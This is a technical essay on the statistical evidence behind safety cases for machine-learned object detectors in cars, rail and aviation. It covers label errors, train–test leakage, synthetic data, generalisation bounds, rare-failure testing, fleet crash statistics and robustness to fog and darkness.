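Wrong labels are hard to count because they look like correct ones. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) list inaccurate data labels as an AI safety concern. For each concern, they want requirements that the evidence either meets or fails. One such requirement might be that fewer than 1% of test-set labels are wrong.

The standard way to check label accuracy is to have experts relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels, then count the differences. If they examine 1,000 labels and find 20 wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2% to 3.1%. Finding no errors in a random sample of about 300 labels would support, at 95% confidence, the requirement that no more than 1% of labels are wrong.

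The sample must consist of whole images. If the experts only re-examine existing boxes, as in Hawkins's check on accuracy, they will find badly drawn boxes but miss any pedestrian whom nobody marked. A missing box is usually worse for a safety case than a badly drawn one, because the model is trained to treat the pedestrian as background, and the test then counts its failure to detect the pedestrian as correct.

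Two independent annotators can help estimate how many objects are missing from the labels. Suppose one marks 950 people in a set of images and the other marks 940, with 900 in common. The second annotator found about 95% of the people the first one marked. If the second annotator found the same share of all the people in the images, the true total is about 992. Together they marked 990, so both missed about two. This estimate assumes that they miss people independently. In practice, both are likely to overlook the same people who are hard to see, such as someone in dark clothes at dusk, so the number missed is probably higher.

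Label errors limit what a test can show. If m is the model's measured error rate and e is the share of wrong labels in the test set, the true error rate t lies in the range

m − e ≤ t ≤ m + e.

If 2% of the labels in a test set are wrong and the measured error rate is 5%, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 7%, so the test can't show whether the model meets a limit of 5%. A perfect model would appear wrong 2% of the time, and no score on this test set could demonstrate an error rate of 0.1%.

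Many teams reduce the uncertainty by re-examining only the cases where model and label disagree. This takes less work than checking every label, but it makes the result look better than it is, because it removes the label errors that wrongly counted against the model and leaves those where model and label are wrong in the same way. These shared errors are likely when the same annotators labelled the training and test data using the same instructions.

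*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) rates public driving datasets on nine properties based on ISO/PAS 8800, according to whether enough information is available to support a safety argument. For accuracy, it accepts a documented labelling specification, a quality-assurance process or a measured error rate, so a dataset can get credit even if nobody has measured how many of its labels are wrong. That is reasonable for a survey of documentation, but a safety case needs a measured error rate.

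### Near-identical frames on both sides of the split

Data leakage occurs when information from the test set gets into training. With video, this can happen even though no image appears twice. In the earlier example, a car filmed a stop sign about 170 times on its approach, moving only 46 centimetres between frames. If developers assign 20% of all frames to the test set at random, about 34 frames of that sign go into it and the other 136 stay in the development data. For a typical test frame, the chance that the frame just before it or just after it is in the development data is

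1 − 0.2² = 96%.

The model can then do well by memorizing this sign and the hedge behind it, which won't help with a sign it has never seen. The split still meets EASA's condition that the test set share no data points with the other sets, because each frame belongs to only one set.

To prevent this, developers should keep all frames of one sign in the same split, or better, all frames from one route or town. This makes the effective dataset much smaller. Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing and doesn't say whether they come from video. If they did, with 30 frames of each sign, the 52,000 images would show only about 1,700 physical signs, or 40 per class, and the internal test would contain about eight different stop signs. Altered copies, such as training images with artificial fog added, should also stay with their originals because they are not new images.

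To assess whether the data splits are independent, *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* checks for an explicit data-splitting policy and an analysis of leakage or overlap. Hawkins also requires that people outside the development team create the final verification set. This prevents developers from choosing convenient test images, but a separate team that films the same roads can still produce near-duplicates of the development data.

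Rail developers have fewer ways to split their data into training and test sets. *RailGoerl24* describes 12,205 frames, all recorded at one test centre, with 33,556 boxes around people, and reports that public rail data is still far scarcer than road data. Developers can put different recordings in the training and test sets, but no split of this dataset can show whether a detector works on a line that was not in its training data.

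### Tools that look for suspicious data

Nobody can re-examine every label by hand, so researchers have built tools to find suspicious ones. A team from the University of Applied Sciences Düsseldorf and the train maker Siemens Mobility developed two, called ECS and QI². Both are based on the expectation that similar inputs have similar outputs.

Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2023), in *ECS*, sort every pair of data points by whether the inputs are close together and whether the outputs are:

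| | Same label | Different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Similar images | Expected | Possible wrong label, or a hard case |
| Dissimilar images | Variety within a class | Expected |

If an image has many close neighbours with other labels, its own label may be wrong. An image with hardly any close neighbours is isolated, and the dataset may have too few examples of its kind. The team tried the method on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. With ten digits, random labels would differ from their neighbours' about 90% of the time. The team therefore flagged an image as possibly mislabelled if more than 180 (90%) of its 200 nearest neighbours counted as close but had a different label. This flagged 804 images, or 1.3% of the collection.

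Geerkens, Sieberichs and colleagues (2023), in *QI2*, condense the comparison into a number. For a set P of data points, they measure the distance between the inputs and between the outputs of every pair, divide each by its average, and calculate

QI²(P) = (1 / |P²|) · Σ (d_in − d_out)²,

where |P²| is the number of pairs. The result is zero if the outputs differ exactly in proportion to the inputs. The tool repeats the calculation for growing neighbourhoods around every point. Where 99 neighbours have the same label and one does not, nearly all output distances are zero and so is their average, almost. Dividing by that tiny average makes the few remaining distances enormous, and the odd point stands out as a steep rise in the plot. Geerkens and colleagues propose a requirement that someone validate the label of every potential outlier in neighbourhoods of 10 to 50 examples, with the range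 depending on the safety integrity level.

That requirement is practical and an assessor could audit it, but it is uncertain how well it would work on a railway. Neither paper reports how many of the flagged digits have wrong labels, or how many wrong labels the tools miss. In the ECS trial, the number of suspect data points depends on thresholds that the user chooses, although both papers present the tools as usable without prior assumptions about the data.

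The measure of similarity is a bigger problem. The team compared the digit images pixel by pixel. Sieberichs and colleagues note that this usually works badly on images but is acceptable here because every digit is centred. In a high-definition picture of a railway line, a distant person of 20 × 50 pixels occupies 0.05% of the image, and a passing cloud changes far more pixels than the person. A useful measure would have to be sensitive to people but not to clouds, and would probably come from another trained model.

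These tools also look for labels that differ from those of similar images, so they miss consistent mistakes. If annotators never mark people lying on the track, the labels on all those images match, and the tools have no mismatch to detect.

Sieberichs and colleagues suggest that removing the 804 digits could improve data quality. For a safety function, this would often be a mistake. A strange-looking 7 with the correct label is a rare but real input, and deleting it makes the dataset cleaner than the inputs the model will receive in operation. EASA's warning about deleting supposed outliers applies here.

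### What the MLEAP project found

The Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) is the most extensive trial of such methods in these sources. EASA commissioned it from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, and Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues (2024) summarise its results in *MLEAP*. The project identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, such as how many variables the data have, how much autonomy the system has and how people label the data. It drew on over 80 references and tested the most promising methods, first on small datasets and then on aviation ones.

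The experiments gave results for tables and images, while those on numerical representations of speech did not yield anything helpful. Ideally a method would isolate each factor, so that a developer could tell whether a poor result came from, say, the sampling or the labelling. No method the project tested could isolate even a subset of them. All gave fuzzy information that needed rigorous analysis by experts, although Belkacem and colleagues consider them useful for structuring an assessment. (The project also studied generalisation, where its mathematical bounds were inconclusive for deep networks.)

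The full report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), gives examples of why data quality measures are hard to interpret. In a dataset of *Titanic* passengers, 8% of the values are missing, but 79% of the rows lack at least one value. The dataset can therefore be rated nearly complete or mostly incomplete, depending on which ratio the developer chooses.

The aviation images show damage to aircraft. For lightning strikes, the project had 28 training images, 6 validation images and 3 test images, too few for any statistical method to make the sample representative. Cleanlab, an off-the-shelf tool that looks for problems in datasets, found that 143 of the 3,659 training images of dents (3.9%) were near-duplicates of others. The project counted near-duplicates within each set, so these figures don't show whether any images had near-duplicates in a different set.

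Cleanlab also flagged three suspected labelling errors, but inspection showed that all three were false alarms in which the model had missed objects that the human labels included. The project attributed this to data leakage, because the tool was run on images that the model had trained on, and therefore drew no conclusion about the quality of the labels. Developers have to plan for such a tool before training to use it properly, for example by training several models that each leave out a different part of the data.

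Another method, principal component analysis, compresses each image into a few numbers so that the whole dataset fits on a plot, where empty areas may reveal missing cases. The project used it to compare the images before and after adding altered copies. The images of lightning strikes filled the plot much better afterwards, which suggests better completeness. The pattern for dents changed markedly, which suggests that the copies may have made those images less representative. Both interpretations are tentative because the plot may partly show how large the boxes around the damage were. The method needs images of equal size, so the project padded the images of smaller damage with zeros, and this padding typically made up about 75% of the picture in the original data.

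The report concludes that comparing two datasets is easier than judging one by itself. Measuring in absolute terms whether a dataset matches the real phenomena "remains an open challenge". Doing so would require knowing the full extent and distribution of those phenomena, and that knowledge would make a dataset much less necessary.

### Synthetic data

Developers can make artificial images when they can't collect enough real ones, for example because it would be dangerous to put people or rocks in front of moving trains. *SynRailObs* (Guo and Rambach, 2025) presents a synthetic dataset of railway obstacles in varied weather and landscapes. It includes people, animals, vehicles and rocks, as well as random polygons. Obstacles that are rare and hard to photograph were generated with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce an image. Models trained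 on the dataset performed consistently across distances and environmental conditions. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the synthetic images are realistic, since a detector could miss the same share of real obstacles at every distance.

A simpler approach is to alter real images. Hawkins's team adds fog with simple mathematical models and uses generative AI for glare and rain, then checks random samples of the AI-generated images. A common model of fog mixes the original colour J of each pixel with the colour A of the fog:

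I = J · e^(−βd) + A · (1 − e^(−βd)),

where d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. If visibility is about 100 metres (β = 0.03 per metre), a sign 20 metres away keeps 55% of its contrast and one 80 metres away keeps 9%. The model therefore needs to know how far away everything is. A cruder filter that whitens the whole image equally makes the near sign too faint or the distant one too clear. Neither version puts droplets on the lens or shows headlights reflecting off the fog.

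Schnitzer and colleagues list "problems with synthetic data" as a safety concern in its own right, because a system trained on such data may not perform as expected in operation. Developers measure the gap between synthetic and real data in several ways. One is to pass both sets of images through a neural network, which turns each image into a list of numbers called features, and compare the averages and spreads. The Fréchet distance does this:

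d² = ‖μ_r − μ_s‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_s − 2(Σ_rΣ_s)^½),

where μ_r and μ_s are the average features of the real and synthetic images, Σ_r and Σ_s describe how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. Another way is to train a classifier to tell real images from synthetic ones. If it is right only half the time on a balanced set, it has found no difference. Developers can also measure the effect on the detector directly, by training it on synthetic images and testing it on real ones, or by comparing its scores on the two kinds.

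A small gap on any of these measures doesn't show that the model behaves the same way on both datasets. The Fréchet distance depends on the features that one particular network computes, and the detector may use others. For example, generated images might have slightly sharper edges around every obstacle. If the network's features don't capture this difference, the distance stays small, but a detector trained on the images may learn to rely on sharp edges and miss real rocks. The distance also summarises whole datasets, so a few badly wrong images hardly affect it.

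Equal scores can mislead as well. Suppose developers recreate 100 real foggy scenes in a simulator, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 10 of the real scenes and 10 of the simulated ones. The measured gap is zero, but the misses might be in 20 different scenes, in which case the simulator predicted none of the real misses. Comparing the results scene by scene would reveal this and is a much better test of a simulator than comparing averages.

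Such a comparison needs real scenes that match the synthetic ones. Developers have plenty of these for ordinary traffic, where they need synthetic data least. They may have none of a person lying on a regional railway line at night, and must then assume that a gap measured in ordinary scenes also holds there.

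## Performance on unseen inputs: test statistics and generalisation bounds

A dataset with correct labels and a realistic proportion of foggy scenes is still only a sample of what the vehicle will encounter. Training fits the model to that sample, including chance patterns such as a shadow across most of the stop signs. A detector that misses 2% of the signs in its training images will therefore usually miss more on the road. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on the development data and its expected error in operation.

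One of EASA's objectives is that "the applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds", and a later objective is to verify them with the test set. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its expected error on unseen inputs, and it holds with a stated probability.

### The bound that EASA prints

EASA defines the gap as

G(f, D_train) = ‖E_out(f, m) − E_in(f, D_train, m)‖,

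where f is the trained model, D_train is its training set and m is the error metric, such as the share of wrong answers. E_in is the error on the training data and E_out is the expected error in operation. A bound then has the form

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ,

where ε is the size of gap that the applicant can tolerate and δ is the accepted probability of exceeding it. The probability refers to the luck of the draw in collecting data. If many teams each drew their own training set of the same size from the same operating conditions, fewer than a share δ of them would end up with a gap of ε or more.

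As an example, EASA prints a bound that goes back to work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971:

G < √[ (d_vc · log(2|D_train| / d_vc) + log(1/δ)) / |D_train| ].

Here |D_train| is the number of training examples, log is the natural logarithm and d_vc is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the model family is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the family can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no labels. For example, straight lines on a plane have a VC dimension of three, because a line can separate the "yes" corners of a triangle from the "no" corners however they are labelled, but no set of four points can be separated under every labelling. A very flexible family can fit even random labels, so a low training error is weak evidence of low error on new inputs.

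With a VC dimension of 10,000, one million training examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the bound is

√[ (10,000 × log 200 + log 20) / 1,000,000 ] ≈ √0.053 ≈ 0.23.

A model with a training error of 2% could be wrong almost 25% of the time in operation and still be within the bound. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion examples. A VC dimension of 10,000 is also optimistic, because networks with millions of parameters usually have VC dimensions in the millions. At one million, the same dataset gives a bound of 0.83, and the maximum possible error is 1.

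The bound is loose because it has to hold for every function in the family at once, including those that training would never select. EASA acknowledges that, for large models such as neural networks, these bounds are often too large unless there is an unreasonable amount of training data. It doesn't rule out tighter bounds in future, and mentions compressing the model as one way to get them.

### What a held-out test gives

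In the meantime, EASA allows applicants to obtain a bound from the test phase. Once the model is frozen, the flexibility of its family no longer matters, because the test data had no influence on which function training selected. For n independent test cases, each scored as right or wrong, Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference between the test error and the expected error:

P(|E_out − E_test| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²), which gives ε = √[ log(2/δ) / 2n ].

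With 10,000 test cases and 95% confidence, ε is about 0.014, which is 17 times tighter than the VC bound and uses a hundredth as many examples. If the detector misses 5% of the test signs, its true miss rate is between 3.6% and 6.4%. An exact binomial calculation narrows this range to about 4.6% to 5.4%, because Hoeffding's inequality must also cover the worst case, an error rate near 50%.

Neither calculation works for mAP, because that score comes from ranking all the detections in the test set together. A team with a required mAP of 0.90 would need another method, such as recalculating mAP on many random resamples of the test images.

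The 0.014 limit is also valid for only one model. If a team tests 100 finished versions and keeps the best, the limit has to hold for all of them at once, so δ is replaced with δ/100 and the limit rises to 0.020. That correction doesn't help if the team has used the test results to design the next version. EASA warns that the applicant may then need a new test set.

### What MLEAP found about the bounds

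The MLEAP project selected several generalisation bounds and tried them on small models before applying them to its aviation examples: transcribing air traffic control radio, finding damage in photographs of aircraft and imitating the collision avoidance tables. Belkacem and colleagues report that moderately sized networks can have precise bounds, which give some confidence that behaviour on the test set will persist on unseen inputs. The bounds computed for deep neural networks were inconclusive. The bounds also behaved differently across network architectures, so the project warns against generalising from the results of a single method.

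Some measures estimate a network's complexity from the size of its parameters (their norm), on the theory that simpler networks generalise better. According to the project's review of existing practice, some of these measures correlate negatively with generalisation. A team that used one to choose between two networks could end up with the one that does worse on new inputs.

For perception, the evidence for meeting EASA's objective therefore comes mainly from the held-out test. The theoretical bounds fail for the deep networks that read camera images, while the small networks that have useful bounds tend to do jobs that engineers can check in other ways. Belkacem and colleagues also point out that the bounds depend on assumptions about data quality. They recommend adding hypothesis tests, simulation and conformal prediction, which attaches error margins to individual outputs.

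### Tests without a failure

Safety requirements often concern failures so rare that a test may contain none. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is at most about

3/n

with 95% confidence. Demonstrating a rate of one in a thousand therefore takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and one in a million takes three million.

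The stop-sign example assumed a limit of one missed sign in 20,000. Showing that the model meets this limit would require a test on 60,000 signs without a miss. At 200 signs per 1,000 miles, the test car would have to drive 300,000 miles without passing the same sign twice, which is expensive but feasible for a large manufacturer.

A single miss raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the team would then need about 95,000 signs. Even a detector that misses one sign in 40,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 60,000 signs without a miss. A detector with a tenth of the permitted miss rate has a 74% chance. Developers should plan for this before they collect the data, because extending a test until the result looks good invalidates the 95% confidence level.

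### When the samples are related or come from the wrong mix

All these formulas count independent trials, which successive video frames are not. Images from one drive also share the weather, the town and any dirt on the lens. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size,

n_eff = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of images in each group and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group. For 10,000 images from 100 drives, a modest correlation of 0.1 leaves an effective sample of about 920, and the Hoeffding limit grows from 0.014 to roughly 0.045. If the errors within a drive are perfectly correlated, the test amounts to 100 trials. Developers can estimate ρ by comparing how much the error rate varies between drives with how much it would vary by chance, but only if they have recorded which drive each image came from.

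The formulas also hold only if the test cases come from the same mix of conditions as the vehicle's future inputs. Reweighting, as in the fog example, corrects the proportions only if the test includes every condition. If 1% of real driving takes place in conditions that the test left out, the true failure rate could be almost one percentage point higher than the measured one. That may be tolerable when the required limit is 5%, but not when it is one in a million. Under the formulas, three million trials without a failure support a claim of one in a million, but if one real scene in 100,000 is of a kind missing from the test and the model always fails on it, the true rate is ten times the limit.

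Breaking down the results by condition quickly leaves few test images in each group. Hawkins's list of conditions has 1,728 combinations, so 10,000 test images would provide about six for each on average. Six images without a miss show, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate for that combination is below 39%.

### Why testing cannot show very low rates

The amount of testing needed to show a low failure rate was a problem for conventional software long before cars used learned detectors. Regulators usually look for a rate of no more than one per billion flight hours for an airliner's most serious failures. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. A thousand copies running day and night would need about 340 years, and engineers would have to start again if they changed the software.

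Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method could establish the failure rates required of such software. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the decline in failures as engineers fix mistakes, also need too much testing. They also considered fault-tolerant designs, which run several separately written programs side by side so that the others can outvote one that fails. The calculated benefit depends on the programs failing independently, and demonstrating that to the required accuracy is as hard as the original problem. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be scientifically justified.

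Quantifying modest levels of reliability can still be useful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards therefore tend not to require it, and a team that only follows the standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. A learned detector with a requirement of one miss in 20,000 signs is closer to Ashmore's case than to Butler and Finelli's. Testing the whole vehicle's rate of fatal accidents before it goes into service is infeasible.

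Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that test driving alone could not provide sufficient evidence that automated cars are safe. People die on American roads at a rate of roughly 1.1 per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three an automated fleet would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. Showing that it is somewhat better takes far more miles, because the test must then distinguish two similar rates. Their totals ranged from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, which would have taken the fleets of the time tens or hundreds of years to drive.

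### Starting from prior evidence

The rule of three uses only the test results, whereas a Bayesian analysis starts from the confidence that earlier evidence justifies. One of the researchers who reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem in this way explains the reasoning in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list. The researchers asked how much safe driving adds to the claims a developer could already make. They regard this as more realistic because any developer will have taken abundant precautions before putting a car on the road.

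A simplified calculation shows how this works. Say the design reviews, simulations and component tests justify 90% confidence that the car's rate of fatal crashes is one per billion miles. The other 10% is the chance that something is wrong and the rate is one per ten million. The car then drives 30 million miles without a fatal crash. A good car would do this 97% of the time and a bad one only 5% of the time, so confidence in the good rate rises to

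(0.9 × 0.97) / (0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 99.4%.

That is a strong result from about a ninth of the mileage that the rule of three demanded.

Much of the increase in confidence comes from assuming that a bad car has a very high fatal crash rate. If a bad car instead averages one fatal crash per 50 million miles, still about twice the human rate, it has a 55% chance of completing 30 million miles without a fatal crash. Confidence then rises only from 90% to 94%. An assessor can seldom tell which assumption is right, so conservative versions of the method use the least favourable starting assumption compatible with the evidence.

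The researcher similarly concedes in the mailing-list message that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence one had before. The method is a sound way to combine evidence, but someone still has to justify the 90%, and if that figure is only an expert's impression, the 99.4% is no more objective.

### What fleet mileage shows

Automated fleets have grown greatly since 2016. By the end of June 2026, Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. It reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent. The published figures imply about three of these, where the human rate would have produced about 58. Three is a small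 count, but chance can't explain so large a difference, because the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for a count of three is below nine.

The data come from Waymo, but independent researchers have reached a similar conclusion by another method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco.

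Both comparisons use an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were also empty, so there were fewer people to injure. I don't think either point comes close to explaining the whole difference, because Waymo's airbag crashes also fell by 82%, and an airbag inflates whether or not anyone is in the car.

The evidence is much thinner for rare events. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes with cyclists, which is compatible with a rate anywhere from 62% lower than that of human drivers to 3.7 times as high. Human drivers in their data were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about six per 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars were in two over that distance, a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have a 6% chance of doing as well. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has not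 driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Outsiders cannot calculate other companies' rates even for common crashes, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

Crash rates are also a poor measure of any one component, because they reflect the combined effect of the detector, the other sensors, the decision software, remote assistance and the reactions of other road users. If a detector misses a stop sign every 50,000 miles, twice the maximum rate assumed earlier, and one miss in 100 leads to an injury crash, the excess misses add 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. Over ten million miles, that is one more crash on top of about seven, too small an increase to distinguish from chance. A safety case therefore could not use the fleet's good record to show that the detector meets its requirement.

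Averages can also hide weaknesses in particular conditions. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. According to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), NHTSA's records contained no Waymo crash in Phoenix related to freeway construction, so the company evidently had other reasons for concern. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, and it can't support claims about snow because its cities have no appreciable snowfall. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations that plays down edge cases and minor incidents, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

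A crash record describes the software and hardware versions that produced it. Waymo pools the miles of all its releases because dividing them would leave too few for each. A new release would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it is better than the average human driver, and another 271 million such miles to show that it is no worse than the fleet so far, which has had three serious crashes in 271 million miles. If the change is small, some of the old record should still apply, and Bayesian researchers have worked on how much. But retraining can alter a network's output on any input, so the developer has to show that the change is small. Recorded drives can help, because the developer can run both versions on the same sensor data and examine every scene where their outputs differ. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough before it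 carries passengers, and later uses the crash statistics to check that the process worked.

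## Robustness to weather, sensor faults and rare scenes

A test set that represents normal operation contains few difficult scenes. Most of the 200 foggy images in the earlier example may show light fog, so a detector could fail in every dense fog bank with little effect on its overall score. Developers therefore also run robustness tests, in which they create or seek out difficult conditions and measure how far performance falls.

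### Stability and robustness

EASA separates two properties. Stability concerns small, ordinary changes, such as noise from a camera sensor. Robustness concerns adverse conditions, such as snow, rare scenes, inputs unlike the training data and deliberate attacks. EASA defines a trained model f as stable if

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε,

which means that any two inputs closer together than δ must give outputs closer together than ε.

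A model can be perfectly stable and still be wrong, for example if it reports a clear track for every image. A useful detector with a yes-or-no output also can't be stable everywhere, because as a person steps out from behind a wall, the output has to switch between two almost identical frames. A practical advantage of stability tests is that they need no labels, since they only compare the model's outputs with each other.

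An international draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2025) uses "robustness" for both properties. It defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances and treats stability as one form of it. It also distinguishes disturbances inside the intended domain from those outside it. For a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany, background noise is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside it. Pavlitska and colleagues use a third scheme, which puts corner cases under generalisation and only disturbed inputs under robustness. A supplier who calls a detector robust may therefore have tested it only against sensor noise, so a safety case should name the disturbances tested.

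EASA asks applicants for three kinds of test:

| What varies | What the applicant checks |
|---|---|
| Training data (replaced examples, noise, wrong labels), random starting values and training settings | Training still produces much the same model |
| Inputs in operation, for example through sensor noise | The outputs hold steady throughout the ODD |
| Adverse conditions, including snow, fog, corner cases, unfamiliar inputs and attacks | Performance stays acceptable |

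The first test matters because two training runs can produce detectors that have the same mAP but miss different signs, in which case evidence about one does not apply to the other. Applicants repeat the second and third tests on the version of the model that will run in the aircraft, because converting a model for other hardware can change its arithmetic.

### A robustness test step by step

A team testing a stop-sign detector in fog could proceed as follows.

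1. Choose the disturbance. The reason may be a known weakness of the sensor or an accident record. Hawkins picks fog because it is particularly hard for the car's camera.
2. Fix the range of severity from the ODD. If the car may drive when visibility is 100 metres or more, the test has to run from clear air to 100 metres. It should go somewhat further, because the car won't leave the fog the moment visibility drops to 99 metres.
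3. Apply the disturbance to labelled images at several levels of severity. The labels stay valid because the sign hasn't moved. Developers should keep the label even when the fog hides the sign completely, since the car still has to stop.
4. Plot performance against severity.
5. Find where the curve crosses the requirement. The ISO/IEC draft says that developers must set and justify this threshold before the test. They should also allow for sampling error. If mAP is 0.905 at one level with an uncertainty of 0.02, the detector may already have failed at a lower level.

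The same procedure works for sensor faults. For dead pixels, severity could be the share of the image that no longer responds. Hawkins suggests that the software preparing the images might reject those with too many dead pixels and trigger a safe state. The test then has to cover the full range of severity the software lets through. If the software rejects images with more than 2% dead pixels and the test stops at 1%, the range between is untested. The pattern also matters, because dead pixels scattered over 0.05% of a high-definition image may do no harm, but the same number in one clump could cover a distant person.

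### What a haze level of 0.5 means on the road

In a test reported by Hawkins, the team added increasing amounts of artificial haze to images to simulate fog. The selected detector maintained the required mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. The test was meant to show that the component is at least as good as a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog.

That result has no unit. Hawkins doesn't convert 0.5 into metres of visibility, and the requirement itself lists fog only as none, low, medium or high. The conversion depends on how the haze works. Suppose a level of 0.5 mixes every pixel half and half with the colour of fog, so that every object keeps half its contrast. In the fog formula given earlier, the share that remains at distance d is e^(−βd), where β is about 3 divided by the visibility V. Setting this share to one half gives

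V ≈ 3d / log 2 ≈ 4.3d.

A haze level of 0.5 would then correspond to a visibility of about 350 metres for a sign 80 metres away. For a sign 20 metres away, the visibility would be 87 metres, but a car doing 50 km/h reaches that sign in 1.4 seconds. The safety requirement extends to 80 metres. At that distance, a visibility of 100 metres leaves only 9% of a sign's contrast, which is a haze level of 0.91, far above the highest level at which the detector met its requirement.

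To relate the artificial haze level to real fog, the developers would have to photograph signs at known distances in fog while measuring visibility beside the camera. They could then work out which haze level matches each combination of distance and visibility, and compare the detector's results on real and artificial images scene by scene. Comparing the detector with a competent driver requires a separate experiment in which people look for the same signs in the same fog, but Hawkins does not report one.

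The result is still useful for comparing models, and it could lead to a limit on the ODD. Hawkins mentions restricting the system to a certain level of fog as one possible response to test findings. The car would then need a runtime monitor to estimate how thick the fog is.

### Where the bad weather comes from

| Method | Realism | Cost | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding weather to real images | Limited to the effects in the formula | Very low | Exact severity, with the same scene in clear weather |
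| Recording real weather | Highest | High, with long waits for rare weather | None; developers can only measure the severity |
| Test track or fog chamber | Real sensors and objects, but artificial weather and few scenes | High | Good and repeatable |
| Full simulation | Depends on the models of sensor and scene | High to build, low per run | Complete, including dangerous scenes |

Adding weather by formula is popular because it takes little effort. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses a benchmark with 27 artificial corruptions of camera and lidar data at five levels of severity. These levels make it easy to compare detectors, but "fog, level 3" has the same problem as a haze level of 0.5. The paper also uses DENSE, a dataset from more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe that includes real fog with visibilities of 20 to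 100 metres. Its real-world check still had only 442 fog samples.

Other real collections are smaller. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that one of them, Foggy Driving, has 101 images. If a detector failed on ten of those images, its true failure rate in such fog could be between about 5% and 17%. Images recorded in bad weather are also hard to label, because conditions such as fog obscure objects for the annotators too.

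Artificial fog from a machine lets developers test a real sensor, but usually over short distances. *Fog-FWL* (2026), a lidar dataset recorded this way, is limited to nearby vehicles. A lidar sends out laser pulses and detects objects from peaks in the returning light. *Fog-FWL* shows that in dense fog, the conventional method of picking peaks discards most of the returns from objects. A better detector can't recover those returns, so a test that adds fog to the finished lidar points may miss this failure.

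The ISO/IEC draft recommends pairs of inputs that differ only in the disturbance. Formulas and simulators produce such pairs easily, and a fog chamber can too. Recordings of real weather usually come as two separate collections, so the roads, traffic and cameras may differ as well as the weather.

### Camera detectors in fog, rain, snow and darkness

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five camera detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, an American driving dataset. They then tested them on ACDC, a separate collection of real scenes in bad weather and at night. These are the average precisions, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, for YOLO11m, the detector with the best score in clear weather:

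| | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| People | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Buses | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Trucks | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Mean (mAP) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Darkness was the worst condition for all five detectors, which lost between 50% and 63% of their clear-weather mAP. YOLO11m found 36% of the labelled people at night, compared with 55% in clear daylight. Its precision for people hardly changed, so darkness mainly caused missed people rather than false detections. The shares of people found depend on the confidence threshold, and mAP does not show them. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* also criticises weather research in general for usually reporting average precision instead of the miss rate at the threshold a vehicle would use.

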